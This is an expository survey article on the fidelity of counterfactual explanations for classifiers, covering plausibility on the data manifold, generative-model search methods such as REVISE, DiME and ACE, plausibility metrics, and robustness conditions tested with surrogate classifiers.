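# Fidelity of Counterfactual Explanations: Plausible Changes and Robust Classifier Responses

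## Counterfactual explanations and what fidelity means for them

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to change for a classifier to put it in a different class. It is a method from explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. It suits models whose inner workings are too complicated to read. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might be that a higher income would have led to approval. For an image classifier, the explanation is usually another image.

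In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort photographs of faces into "blond" and "not blond". They used CelebA, a collection of face photographs with labels for 40 attributes. For a photograph x, such a classifier computes a score f(x), which is positive for "blond" and negative for "not blond". The inputs at which the score switches sign form the decision boundary. For example, x might be a portrait of a blond woman with a positive score. This original photograph is called the factual. If darkening her hair and changing nothing else brings the score below zero, the decision flips, and the altered photograph, written x̃, is a counterfactual. Comparing the two photographs shows that the classifier responds to hair colour, as it should.

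Other changes can flip the same classifier's decision. In Bender and colleagues' example, adding a beard also turns "blond" into "not blond". Beards have nothing to do with blondness, but Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that the CelebA label "Blond Hair" tends to occur with "Female" and "Heavy Makeup". A classifier can therefore get many answers right partly by recognising women. It may also be possible to flip the decision by changing thousands of pixels, each too slightly to see. The picture would still show the same blond woman, but the classifier would answer "not blond". The darkened, bearded and imperceptibly altered portraits are all counterfactuals, though a person can learn very different things from them. Fidelity is meant to capture part of that difference.

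### The search for a counterfactual

Bender and colleagues write the standard search as an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x̃) over all x̃, subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M

Here d(x, x̃) is the distance between the factual and the candidate. The condition f(x̃) < 0 means the predicted class must flip, given that the factual has a positive score. The constraint x̃ ∈ M means the candidate must lie on the data manifold M. A perfect solver would return the nearest realistic input on the other side of the decision boundary.

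The data manifold is the small region of input space where realistic inputs lie. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels is a point in a space of 120,000 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Photographs of faces occupy a tiny part of it. Nobody has a formula for that part, so most methods for images approximate it with a generative model, a model trained to produce realistic inputs, and use that model to keep the search near the manifold. Bender and colleagues also measure the distance d along the manifold, following a path through realistic images.

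The distance term is needed because the two constraints alone are too easy to satisfy. Any photograph of a dark-haired stranger is realistic and gets a negative score. But the stranger also has a different face and stands in front of a different background, so the comparison would not reveal which of these differences mattered to the classifier. The meaning of "near" is largely unsettled. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the usual counterfactual as the closest alternative input with a different outcome, and observe that explanation methods define closeness differently. By their classification, nearly all existing methods return new feature values that are enough to change the decision for one input. The rarer methods identify the features necessary for the decision, or explain a whole class at once.

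The search goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, and their version had no manifold constraint. They were writing about European data protection law, and wanted an explanation that a rejected loan applicant could use without understanding the model. Their example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan at £45,000. To find such statements automatically, they proposed to solve

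min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x′ is their symbol for the counterfactual and y′ is the score it should reach. The squared term measures how far the candidate's score still is from y′, and λ sets how heavily that gap counts against the distance. In practice they solve for x′, raise λ and solve again, until the score is close enough to the target. For d they suggested adding up the absolute changes in all features, after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature normally varies. A distance of this kind tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the result easier to tell someone.

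Their own experiment with law-school records shows what can go wrong without M. A small neural network predicted students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and the search had to find changes that would bring the predicted grade to the overall average. With an ordinary squared distance, the search set race, which can only be 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When Wachter and colleagues forced race to be 0 or 1, the search instead pushed the grade averages out of range, from 3.7 to −1.6 for one student and from 2.7 to 8.4 for another. Dividing each variable's contribution by its spread brought the grades back to normal values, so in a table with three columns a better distance achieves much of what a manifold constraint would.

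Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that they had no comparable remedy for images. The difficulty was adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the classifier errs although the true class has not changed. The blond portrait with its invisible pixel changes is one. Algorithms that attack classifiers look for such inputs. DeepFool, for instance, seeks the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted class, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". They suspected that the resulting images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the factual.

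Under these definitions, the bearded portrait is strictly an adversarial example too, because the woman in it is still blond. But if the classifier uses signs of sex as a cue, adding a beard should have a similar effect on many other faces, whereas the invisible pattern may work only on this photograph and with this classifier's particular weights. A useful notion of fidelity has to distinguish the beard from the pattern.

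### Three meanings of "fidelity"

In much of explainable AI, fidelity means how closely an explanation imitates the model it explains. A common way to explain a complicated model is to build a simpler one that behaves like it and interpret that instead. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) defines fidelity as the degree to which an interpretation method agrees with the network's mapping from inputs to outputs, and calls it arguably the most important property. One can measure it by running both models on the same inputs and counting how often their outputs agree.

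The result depends on which inputs are used. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced the explanation method LIME, calls for local fidelity, meaning agreement near the prediction being explained. Local fidelity does not guarantee agreement elsewhere, because a feature can matter a great deal near one input and hardly at all across the whole dataset. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a framework for assessing explanation methods, includes a closely related property called soundness. Under this framework, anyone who explains a model through a mimic should measure the error the mimic introduces.

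A second classifier trained to imitate the one under explanation is called a surrogate classifier. Surrogates turn up in work on counterfactuals too, mostly in another role, as a check on whether a flip carries over to a similar classifier with different weights. (Some authors also call a generative model a "surrogate", because it stands in for the data. That is a different thing.)

A counterfactual x̃ can be put directly into the original classifier, so there is no need to imitate the classifier. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues point out in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2024) that every valid counterfactual, meaning one that the classifier puts in the target class, therefore has full local fidelity by construction. This makes fidelity nearly useless for choosing between counterfactuals. They trained a simple classifier on images of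 handwritten digits and had three search methods turn the same nine into a seven. The classifier gave all three results a very high probability of being a seven, so all three have perfect fidelity in this weak sense. Yet one was almost indistinguishable from the original nine, another looked like an adversarial example, and only the third looked at all plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore use "faithfulness" instead, by which they mean agreement with what the model has learned about the data.

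Bender and colleagues also use the term fidelity, but they set a stricter requirement for it. They start from older work on expert systems, programs that reasoned with explicit rules. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, had a rule that a gram-negative coccus was probably *Neisseria*. A program could explain such a conclusion truthfully by looking up the rule it had used. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) listed fidelity first: to earn trust, an explanation "must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning". They wanted the program to generate its explanations from the same knowledge that it used to solve problems, because text that a programmer had written in advance might no longer match the system as it changed.

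Two years later, in the book chapter *Explanation in Second Generation Expert Systems* (1993), William Swartout and Johanna Moore named five desiderata for explanations: fidelity, understandability, sufficiency, low construction overhead and efficiency. Bender and colleagues adopt this list and the chapter's warning that a misleading explanation is worse than none.

The translation to image classifiers is not automatic, because a neural network contains no rule that one could look up and quote. What one can observe is how its output changes when the input changes. Bender and colleagues accordingly put the requirement on the change from x to x̃. A counterfactual has fidelity if

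1. the transformation of x into x̃ "is plausible in practice", and
2. the classifier f "responds strongly to this transformation and flips the classification".

They treat plausibility mainly as a requirement that the endpoint of the change, x̃, lie on the data manifold. This excludes the grade average of −1.6 and, if Wachter and colleagues were right about where adversarial images lie, many invisible pixel patterns. Determining whether an input lies on the manifold is a separate problem.

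The word "strongly" in the other requirement must mean more than a large change in score, since the barely altered nine in Altmeyer and colleagues' experiment also received a very high probability of being a seven. Bender and colleagues go on to describe a "robust model response", which they contrast with spurious local variations of f that do not represent how f varies more globally. For example, a change can flip the decision by moving the input into a small, isolated region that f assigns to the other class. Such a flip fully satisfies the weak sense of fidelity but not this one, because it reveals little about how f behaves elsewhere. Bender and colleagues accordingly describe validity, the bare fact that the decision flips, as one specific aspect of what they call fidelity.

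The puddles also occur among realistic inputs, so a plausible counterfactual is not necessarily robust. According to Bender and colleagues, most leading methods for images use a generative model to keep changes plausible but have no mechanism for anything beyond plausibility.

A counterfactual can meet both requirements even if the classifier is wrong. If the classifier treats a beard as evidence against blondness across many faces, the bearded portrait can be a high-fidelity counterfactual. It accurately shows that the classifier uses the wrong cue, and finding such cues is one of the main reasons for making counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues similarly noted in 2017 that a counterfactual describes what a decision depends on, which need not match any causal relationship in the world.

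Later work has applied the two-part requirement beyond its first setting. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026) applies it to graphs, including molecules, where a plausible change must also obey chemical rules such as the number of bonds an atom can form. Bender, Kunz and colleagues restate it for images and split the robust response into two formal conditions, one on the neighbours of x̃ and one on the direction of the change.

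Two other items on Swartout and Moore's list, understandability and sufficiency, concern whether people can use an explanation, which fidelity does not guarantee. Understandability requires that only a few meaningful features change between factual and counterfactual, so a molecule changed throughout can flip the classifier robustly without helping a chemist. Sufficiency requires enough information to act on, which for the blond portrait means several different counterfactuals, one with darker hair and another with the beard.

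## When a change to the input is plausible

Without a formula for the data manifold, researchers rely on conditions that they can estimate from data, and these conditions admit different counterfactuals.

### What counts as a realistic input

In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) assume that the data fill a thin layer around a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. They define a counterfactual as the nearest point in this layer that the classifier assigns to the target class with at least a chosen confidence. Like Bender and colleagues, they measure distance along the surface. A slightly rotated handwritten digit can differ from the original in many pixels and still be almost the same digit. Under this definition, an input is either in the layer or outside it, so an unusual face in the layer counts as just as plausible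 as a common one.

Other papers judge plausibility by probability density, which is high where data points crowd together and low where they are sparse. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) accepts a candidate only if its density p(x̃) exceeds a threshold. *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder and Hammer, 2020) treats such a threshold as a way of keeping candidates on the manifold. However, a portrait in an odd pose is on the manifold because it is a real photograph, but such portraits are rare, so its density may fall below the threshold. The threshold also has no natural value, since density depends on the units used to record the pixels.

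Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, set a stricter condition, that x̃ must be likely together with the target label. Formally, p(x̃, y) ≥ δ, where y is the target class and p is the joint density of inputs and true labels. The bearded portrait may well have enough density overall, because bearded blond people exist. But its correct label is still "blond", so its joint density with "not blond" is close to zero. The stricter condition therefore rejects the added beard but accepts the darkened hair.

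Artelt and Hammer prove that, under their definition, all perfect classifiers have the same counterfactuals. A classifier that makes no errors on the data already gives the label y to every input with p(x̃, y) ≥ δ, so requiring the decision to flip adds nothing, and the counterfactuals can be computed without a classifier. In a weaker version of the theorem, the classifier has to be right only at the factual and at the nearest sufficiently dense point of each other class. Artelt and Hammer present this as a way to simplify the computation, but for fidelity it is more of a problem, because a counterfactual that can be found without the classifier mainly describes the data. Overall density seems a better condition for finding a classifier's mistakes, since it doesn't constrain the true label.

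In some domains, simple rules can show that a change is implausible. A molecule in which a carbon atom has five bonds is impossible, however much it resembles real molecules. Credit records also follow rules, and a method that uses a learned model of the data can propose records that break them. Joshi and colleagues applied their method to clients whom a classifier predicted would default. For one client, it proposed a most recent bill of about 2,060 but a highest bill over the last six months of about 1,549, and it set the number of months with high spending to 1.9. The older method they used for comparison made a similar error, proposing a most recent payment of 6,010 while leaving the highest payment of the last six months at 110.

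One remedy is to build the rule into the representation. Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Diffeomorphic Optimization*, work with protein models that assemble the backbone from rigid pieces with fixed bond lengths and angles, so no step of a search can distort the bonds inside a piece. However, rules exclude only impossible changes, so the rules of a credit table would still allow an implausible one, such as a hundredfold rise in income by next month.

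### A plausible endpoint and a plausible change

All of these conditions concern x̃ alone. The photograph of the dark-haired stranger can satisfy all of them, yet it is not a plausible change to the photograph of the blond woman. The distance term penalizes the stranger's photograph, but a short distance does not guarantee that one input could change into the other.

In *FACE* (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) give the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who are told to double their salary. People with that salary exist, but the applicants would first have to improve their skills. FACE therefore looks for a counterfactual that can be reached from the original input along a path through dense data. Poyiadzi and colleagues compare four candidates. A is the nearest point across the decision boundary and B lies far beyond it, but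 both are in sparse regions. C and D both lie among many data points. Although C is closer to the original input, they prefer D because it is the only one of the two that can be reached through dense data.

They define the length of a path s as

length = ∫ w(p(s(t))) · |s′(t)| dt

where p is the density and w is a cost that rises as the density falls. In their experiments w(p) = −log p. With this choice, a stretch with density 0.1 costs about 2.3 per unit of distance and a stretch with density 0.9 only about 0.1, so a long detour through dense data can be cheaper than a short cut across a gap. The algorithm approximates such paths with the training examples:

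1. Connect any two examples that lie within a set distance of each other. The cost of the connection is that distance times w of the estimated density at the midpoint.
2. Remove connections that stand for forbidden changes. Sex must stay the same and age can only rise, and applicants can add conditions of their own, such as no divorce.
3. Mark as candidates all examples that have a high enough density and that the classifier puts in the target class with enough confidence.
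4. Find the cheapest path from the factual to a candidate with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FACE's path from a zero to an eight passed through several other zeros. Each step was a separate image from the collection rather than an altered version of the original zero. This matters more for faces, because a gradual morph from one person to another could consist entirely of realistic faces. A path through dense regions of the data can therefore still change who is shown. Artelt and Hammer also object that FACE can return only training examples, which is a serious restriction where data are sparse.

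Requiring a path through dense data may also be too strict. According to *The Causal Uncertainty Principle* (2026), strong interventions can force a path through regions with almost no data. Its example is a drug dose that no cell in the dataset has received. A cell given that dose would really change, but FACE would find no path to the result.

Density reflects which features occur together, but whether a change is plausible depends on what would follow if one feature changed. *DoubleGen* (2025) gives the example of a generative model trained only on smiling faces. The model overrepresents attributes correlated with smiling in the data, so its output does not show how the same population would look if everyone smiled. Causal methods try to model what follows from a change. *Causal Diffusion Autoencoders* (2024) encodes an image, sets one causal factor to a new value, updates the factors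 that depend on it, and decodes the result. For example, if the lamp in a picture is moved, the shadow should move too.

*Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that observational data alone cannot determine image counterfactuals, so a method must also rely on causal assumptions. Several generators can reproduce the same distribution of images and still turn one photograph into qualitatively different counterfactuals. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses partial checks that don't require knowing the true causes: changing nothing should return the original image, making a change and then reversing it should also return the original, and the subject's identity should be preserved. Failing these checks shows that a method is faulty, but a method that passes may still rest on the wrong causal assumptions.

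### How a generative model constrains the search

Most methods for images make no causal assumptions. They start at the factual and take small steps among images that a generative model can produce. Such a model has a decoder g, a network that turns a list of numbers z, the latent code, into an input g(z). After training, codes drawn from a simple distribution, usually a normal distribution, decode to realistic inputs. The set of everything the decoder can produce serves as the learned manifold. Dombrowski and colleagues search it as follows:

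1. Find a code z for the factual, so that g(z) equals x or comes close to it.
2. Decode z, apply the classifier, and calculate how its score would respond to a small change in each entry of z.
3. Move z a small step in the direction that brings the score closer to the target class.
4. Repeat until the classifier assigns the target class with the required confidence, and return g(z).

The chain rule shows what each step does to the image. Take the blond portrait, whose score f has to fall below zero. Let J be the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂g/∂z, which describes how every pixel responds to every entry of the code. If ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, its gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇f. A step of size γ therefore changes the code by −γJᵀ∇f. To first order, a change Δz in the code changes the image by JΔz, which gives

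Δx ≈ −γ J Jᵀ ∇f

Ordinary gradient descent on the pixels would give Δx = −γ∇f, so for a small step the generative model's only effect is to multiply the gradient by JJᵀ.

The singular value decomposition J = UΣVᵀ shows this effect. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in image space, and each singular value σ in Σ is the distance the image moves in one of these directions when the code moves one unit along the matching column of V. Then JJᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, so the step multiplies the part of ∇f in each direction by σ². Suppose that darkening the hair has σ = 1 and a pattern of pixel noise has σ = 0.01. Even if the classifier is 100 times as sensitive to the noise as to the hair, the image moves only 1/100 as far in the noise direction as in the hair direction, because 100 × 0.01² = 0.01.

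The singular values are small in directions off the manifold because the codes spread out about equally in all directions, while the images they decode to must fit into a thin layer. The decoder therefore has to shrink the directions that lead out of the layer, and it shrinks them more when the layer is thinner. Dombrowski and colleagues prove this for normalizing flows, which are invertible networks whose codes have as many entries as the input. If the flow matches the data distribution closely enough, the off-manifold part of JJᵀ goes to zero as the layer gets thinner. They prove a similar result for autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct inputs, and for generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose decoder is trained to produce outputs that a second network can't distinguish from real data. This result also assumes that the decoder can produce every realistic input.

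They also tested the method on data whose manifold they knew exactly, a helix in three-dimensional space with its upper and lower halves as the two classes. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 when the search took steps in the input space and 0.01 when it took them in the latent space.

The derivation covers one small step with a well-trained decoder. Winkler and colleagues extend it to diffusion and flow-matching models, with corrections proportional to the square of the step size. Over many steps, however, the code can drift into regions that training never covered, where the decoder has to extrapolate. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) raises this problem for the method of Dombrowski and colleagues in particular, and proposes penalizing movement wherever the decoder is uncertain. *Counterfactual Explanations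 on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that distances and directions in the latent space do not match those on the manifold, so the nearest code may not give the nearest image. JJᵀ also damps only movement away from the manifold, so the search can still turn the woman into someone else or find an adversarial example that is itself realistic.

### From autoencoders to diffusion models

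The method of Joshi and colleagues, REVISE, is an early latent search of this kind. It uses a variational autoencoder, starts from the encoder's code for the factual, and takes gradient steps to reduce

ℓ(f(g(z)), y) + λ · d(x, g(z))

until the decision flips. The term ℓ penalises any class other than the target y, and λ sets how much closeness to the factual counts. Without the distance term, REVISE becomes the search of Dombrowski and colleagues.

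An autoencoder usually has far fewer latent dimensions than the image has pixels, so encoding and decoding the image changes some details before the search begins. The difference between the factual and the counterfactual then mixes these reconstruction errors with the changes that matter to the classifier. A normalizing flow avoids this because it can be inverted exactly, but every layer must be as large as the input, which takes a lot of memory for large images.

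Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step, allow the search to start from the factual. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, which partially noises the factual and then denoises it. At every denoising step, DiME pushes the image slightly towards both the target class and the factual. An ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy images, so at each step DiME completes the denoising, applies the classifier to the clean result, and carries the gradient back to the noisy image.

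Doing the last part exactly would mean storing derivatives for the whole denoising chain, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead multiply the gradient by 1/√α, where α depends on how much noise the image contains at that step, so the calculation with JJᵀ does not carry over to DiME. The push towards the target class is unfiltered, and realism depends on the remaining denoising steps. The method is also slow. It starts 60 steps from the clean image and needs a new round of denoising at each one, for a total of 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 steps. This is consistent with the figure of about 1,800 steps per counterfactual in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026).

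A year later, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, put the diffusion model in front of the classifier. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the pixels, but the classifier sees the image only after it has passed through a filter F, which adds a little noise and lets the diffusion model remove it. The attack minimises

ℓ(f(F(x′)), y) + λ · d(x, x′)

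where x′ is the image under attack. A fine pixel pattern that F wipes out cannot lower the first term, so the attack has to find changes that survive denoising. ACE does compute derivatives through the filter, which is affordable because it uses only about five denoising steps. Leaving the distance term aside, the earlier derivation then applies again with F in the role of the decoder: a gradient step on x′ moves the filtered image by −γJJᵀ∇f, where J is now the Jacobian of F.

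Denoising can still alter features unrelated to the decision, such as the hairstyle when the aim is to add a smile. ACE therefore marks the regions that changed most, restores the original pixels everywhere else, and has the diffusion model blend the two. *MaskDiME* (2026) develops the idea with masks that adapt during the process, guided by the classifier's gradients. A mask keeps the same person in the same place more directly than a penalty on distance does, but it may also remove faint effects that should follow from the change, such as a different reflection in a window.

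### Measuring plausibility

The simplest measure for a single counterfactual is its distance to real examples of the target class. One can average the distance over many examples, which penalises a realistic but unusual seven, or use only the nearest few. A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, also lists outlier scores that can be computed for a single image. These include an estimated density, the Local Outlier Factor, which compares how crowded the data are around x̃ and around its neighbours, and isolation forests, which count how many random cuts through the data it takes to separate x̃ from everything else. One can compute these scores on the whole dataset or on the target class alone, so the choice between overall and class-specific density applies here too.

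Pixel distances are of little use for judging whether a change is plausible. Dombrowski and colleagues measured how far original faces, adversarial examples and counterfactuals lay from the training images. The distributions of these distances looked the same for all three groups in pixel space, but in the latent space of their normalizing flow, the adversarial examples were clearly farther from the training images than the other two groups.

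IM1 and IM2 are measures for single images that use autoencoders as judges:

IM1 = ‖x̃ − A_t(x̃)‖ / (‖x̃ − A_o(x̃)‖ + ε)

IM2 = ‖A_t(x̃) − A(x̃)‖ / (‖x̃‖₁ + ε)

The autoencoder A_t is trained only on the target class, A_o only on the original class, and A on all classes, while ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Lower values are better for both metrics. An IM1 below 1 means that the target-class autoencoder reconstructs the counterfactual better than the original-class autoencoder does. Because IM1 is a ratio, it can look acceptable even when both reconstructions are poor. The denominator of IM2 is the total brightness of the image, so brighter images tend to score better without being more realistic. Dombrowski and colleagues left IM2 out of their evaluation for this reason.

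The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) applies only to sets of images. It passes two sets through an image-recognition network, summarises each set's features by their mean and covariance, and measures the distance between the summaries. One absurd picture among thousands hardly affects the score. FID also favours methods that change images very little, since a method that returned every factual unchanged would get a perfect score of zero in a comparison with the factuals. Jeanneret and colleagues pointed out this bias in their work on ACE, whose counterfactuals keep most of their original pixels. Their corrected version, sFID, compares the counterfactuals for one part of the data with real images from the other part. On smiles, this raised ACE's score from 1.27 to 3.97, where lower is better.

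Rule checks give a yes or no for a single counterfactual, but they exist only where someone has written down the rules. When even the training data are unavailable, for example because of privacy, the classifier can provide a rough signal of plausibility. *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2021) penalised candidates for which the classifier was likely to be wrong or uncertain. In one example, a search without this penalty reached the desired class with an image that still had missing pixels, while the search with the penalty filled them in. The drawback is that the classifier being explained then helps decide which explanations are realistic.

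These measures do not appear to capture a single property, because two of them rank counterfactuals in almost unrelated ways. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) compared IM1 with the average structural similarity between a counterfactual and real examples of its target class. They used five search methods and nine classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.014 over 22,877 counterfactuals on MNIST and −0.066 over 12,353 on CIFAR-10.

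Kareem and colleagues added a measure from geography, Moran's I, which is close to 1 when neighbouring pixels have similar values and close to 0 when the pixels look random. In one case, the method Alibi-Proto-CF turned a seven into a three but left a checkerboard pattern in a corner, and Moran's I dropped from 0.723 for the original to 0.451. The same method had the best average IM1 on both datasets and the worst average Moran's I. This is a good reason not to rely on IM1 alone, although Moran's I is no general test of realism either, since a smooth blur would score well. Moran's I also correlated only weakly with the similarity measure, at 0.262 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. Kareem and colleagues conclude that one plausibility measure is not enough and that human judgement may be essential.

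### The learned manifold and the true one

The search methods and many of the measures depend on models of the data, and these models make errors in both directions. They leave out some real inputs, usually rare ones. Dombrowski and colleagues had to assume that a GAN can produce every realistic input, but in their CelebA experiments the GAN failed to reproduce an arm in one unusually composed portrait and altered highly structured backgrounds. A search that starts from such a reconstruction has lost part of the factual. It also cannot return a counterfactual that the decoder cannot generate, which is one reason for the criticism that generative models hide a classifier's flaws.

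Learned manifolds also contain unrealistic images. A simpler GAN that Dombrowski and colleagues trained on digits left stray pixels in its output. The learned manifold is by definition the set of images the decoder can produce, so it includes images with those pixels, and restricting the search to the manifold does not exclude them.

A likely latent code does not prevent this. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) presented PLACE, a method that rewards latent codes with a high density for the target class according to a normalizing flow. The paper compared PLACE with REVISE and CLARITY on changing whether a CelebA face smiles. REVISE had the highest average log density at −1,909, followed by PLACE at −1,951 and CLARITY at −2,210. The order was reversed for FID, computed on the decoded images, where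 CLARITY scored best at 105, followed by PLACE at 124 and REVISE at 443.

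## When the classifier's response is robust

Even a realistic counterfactual can owe its flip to a local accident, so one also has to look at the classifier's output around it.

### From a bare flip to a stable one

The search problem sets the weakest condition, f(x̃) < 0. A score of −0.0001 satisfies it, although the slightest further change might undo the flip. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant that an income of £55,000 would be enough. If the model then rejects the same applicant at £55,100, the applicant may suspect that the advice was an artefact of the search and didn't describe the model.

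One fix is to require a margin. The search method of Bender and colleagues, for instance, stops when the score falls below a threshold τ, which can be set below zero. A margin is enough for a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, because the distance from the counterfactual x̃ to the decision boundary is |f(x̃)|/‖w‖. Once the score is negative, lowering it further always moves x̃ farther from the boundary.

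A neural network's score can change steeply, which makes a margin less informative. Suppose that near x̃ the score changes by at most γ per unit of distance, so that γ is a Lipschitz constant of the classifier there. Every input closer to x̃ than |f(x̃)|/γ must then have the same class as x̃. If the score is −2, the class is guaranteed to stay the same within a radius of 2 when γ is 1, but only within 0.02 when γ is 100. Jiang and colleagues report that earlier work found high class scores may not be enough for complex non-linear models. One of the methods they describe looks for counterfactuals in regions where the Lipschitz constant is low.

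The next condition concerns the neighbours directly. Bender, Kunz and colleagues require that the classifier give the counterfactual's class to every input in the set

{ξ ∈ M : ‖ξ − x̃‖ < ϱ}

where ξ stands for any realistic input near x̃ and ϱ is a small radius. For the portrait with darkened hair, this set includes the same woman with slightly lighter brown hair, in slightly warmer light or with her head turned a little. If one of these pictures goes back to "blond", the flip is not stable. The restriction to the manifold M is important, because ordinary image classifiers are so sensitive to adversarial noise that nearly every photograph has an unrealistic neighbour in another class. A condition on all neighbours would exclude almost every counterfactual.

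This condition conflicts with the search for the nearest counterfactual. A perfect solver of the standard problem returns a point almost on the decision boundary, where some realistic neighbours will normally still belong to the original class, however small ϱ is. A stable counterfactual has to lie somewhat further away, by an amount that depends on ϱ. Bender, Kunz and colleagues give no value for ϱ.

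Checking all the neighbours is rarely possible. Virgolin and Fracaros (2023), in *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*, prove that for an arbitrary classifier the class of one neighbour carries no information about the class of another, because a neural network can represent any function, including one whose class regions are full of holes. A random sample of neighbours can miss small holes. If one neighbour in a thousand flips back to the original class, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of missing all such neighbours. Jiang and colleagues describe formal verification tools that can check an entire region around a counterfactual for some neural networks. For images, however, such a region consists mostly of unrealistic inputs, so a counterfactual can fail the check because of a neighbour that doesn't matter.

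### The direction of the change

A flip can be stable within a small radius and still depend on a peculiarity of the classifier that has little to do with its usual behaviour. Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore add a condition on the direction of the change:

|cos(x − x̃, w)| ≈ 1

Here w is the dominant normal of the local decision boundary, the direction perpendicular to it. The absolute cosine is 1 when the change is parallel to w and 0 when it is perpendicular to w. Together with x̃ ∈ M and the condition on the neighbours, this makes up their formal definition of a faithful counterfactual.

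The condition is easiest to apply when the classifier uses one feature. Suppose instead that it uses two, the darkness of the hair h and the presence of male features m, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes

f = 1 − h − m

The blond woman has h = 0 and m = 0, so her score is 1. The normal w gives both features equal weight, so darkening only the hair gives a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, and so does adding only the male features. If hair counted twice as much, the cosines would be 0.89 for the hair edit and 0.45 for the other. The cosine reaches 1 only when an edit changes both features in proportion to their weights. With q equally important features, changing only one gives a cosine of 1/√q. Taken literally, the condition therefore favors counterfactuals that change every feature the classifier uses.

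Bender, Kunz and colleagues describe this mixing as a weakness of older methods. When a classifier has learned a misleading cue, the normal combines the correlated attributes, so a method that moves along it changes hair colour, gender and makeup at once. Editing one feature at a time is easier to understand but may not flip the decision. In the example, even completely black hair only brings the score to 0, exactly on the boundary. The researchers observed something similar on CelebA with a classifier that used both hair colour and sex. Their method usually made the intended edit to one feature, but the other feature still pushed the score towards the original class, and the decision flipped about half the time.

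How the classifier combines its features determines whether there is a single w. The classifier above adds them up, so its boundary is a straight line with one normal. Another classifier might output "blond" only if the hair is light and the face is not male. Its boundary has two sides that meet at a corner, where there is no normal. Darkening the hair crosses one side at a right angle, and adding male features crosses the other at a right angle, so each counterfactual has a cosine of 1 with a different w.

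In Bender, Kunz and colleagues' definition of sufficiency, the local decision may depend on several directions, w₁ to w_q, and the explainer should return one counterfactual for each. This fits with their definition of fidelity if w means the normal at the point where a particular counterfactual crosses the boundary. This reading does not help for the classifier that adds up its features, because hair and male features share one normal and neither edit is aligned with it.

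The cosine also depends on the coordinates. Changing the background affects many more pixels than changing a beard, so it weighs more in pixel space than in a space with one axis per attribute. In pixel space, w is also the direction of the ordinary gradient, which contains much of the invisible noise that a generative model is meant to remove. The condition is therefore useful mainly in a representation whose axes are meaningful.

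### Testing the flip on a second classifier

Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check these conditions directly for images. They rely on indirect checks, most of which come from the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues. The main one uses a surrogate classifier, trained to imitate f from different random starting weights. The surrogate should reproduce the broad patterns that f has learned, but probably not the small pockets that result from f's particular weights.

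Three rates follow. The flip rate (FR) is the share of attempted counterfactuals that flip f, and the non-adversarial rate (NA) is the share of those flips that the surrogate reproduces:

FR = N_flipped / N_total

NA = N_flipped both / N_flipped

The non-adversarial flip rate (NAFR) also counts the failures:

NAFR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(x̃ᵢ) = y] · 1[f_sur(x̃ᵢ) = y]

where N is the number of factuals, y is the target class, f_sur is the surrogate, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In this formula, f(x̃ᵢ) stands for the predicted class and not for the score.

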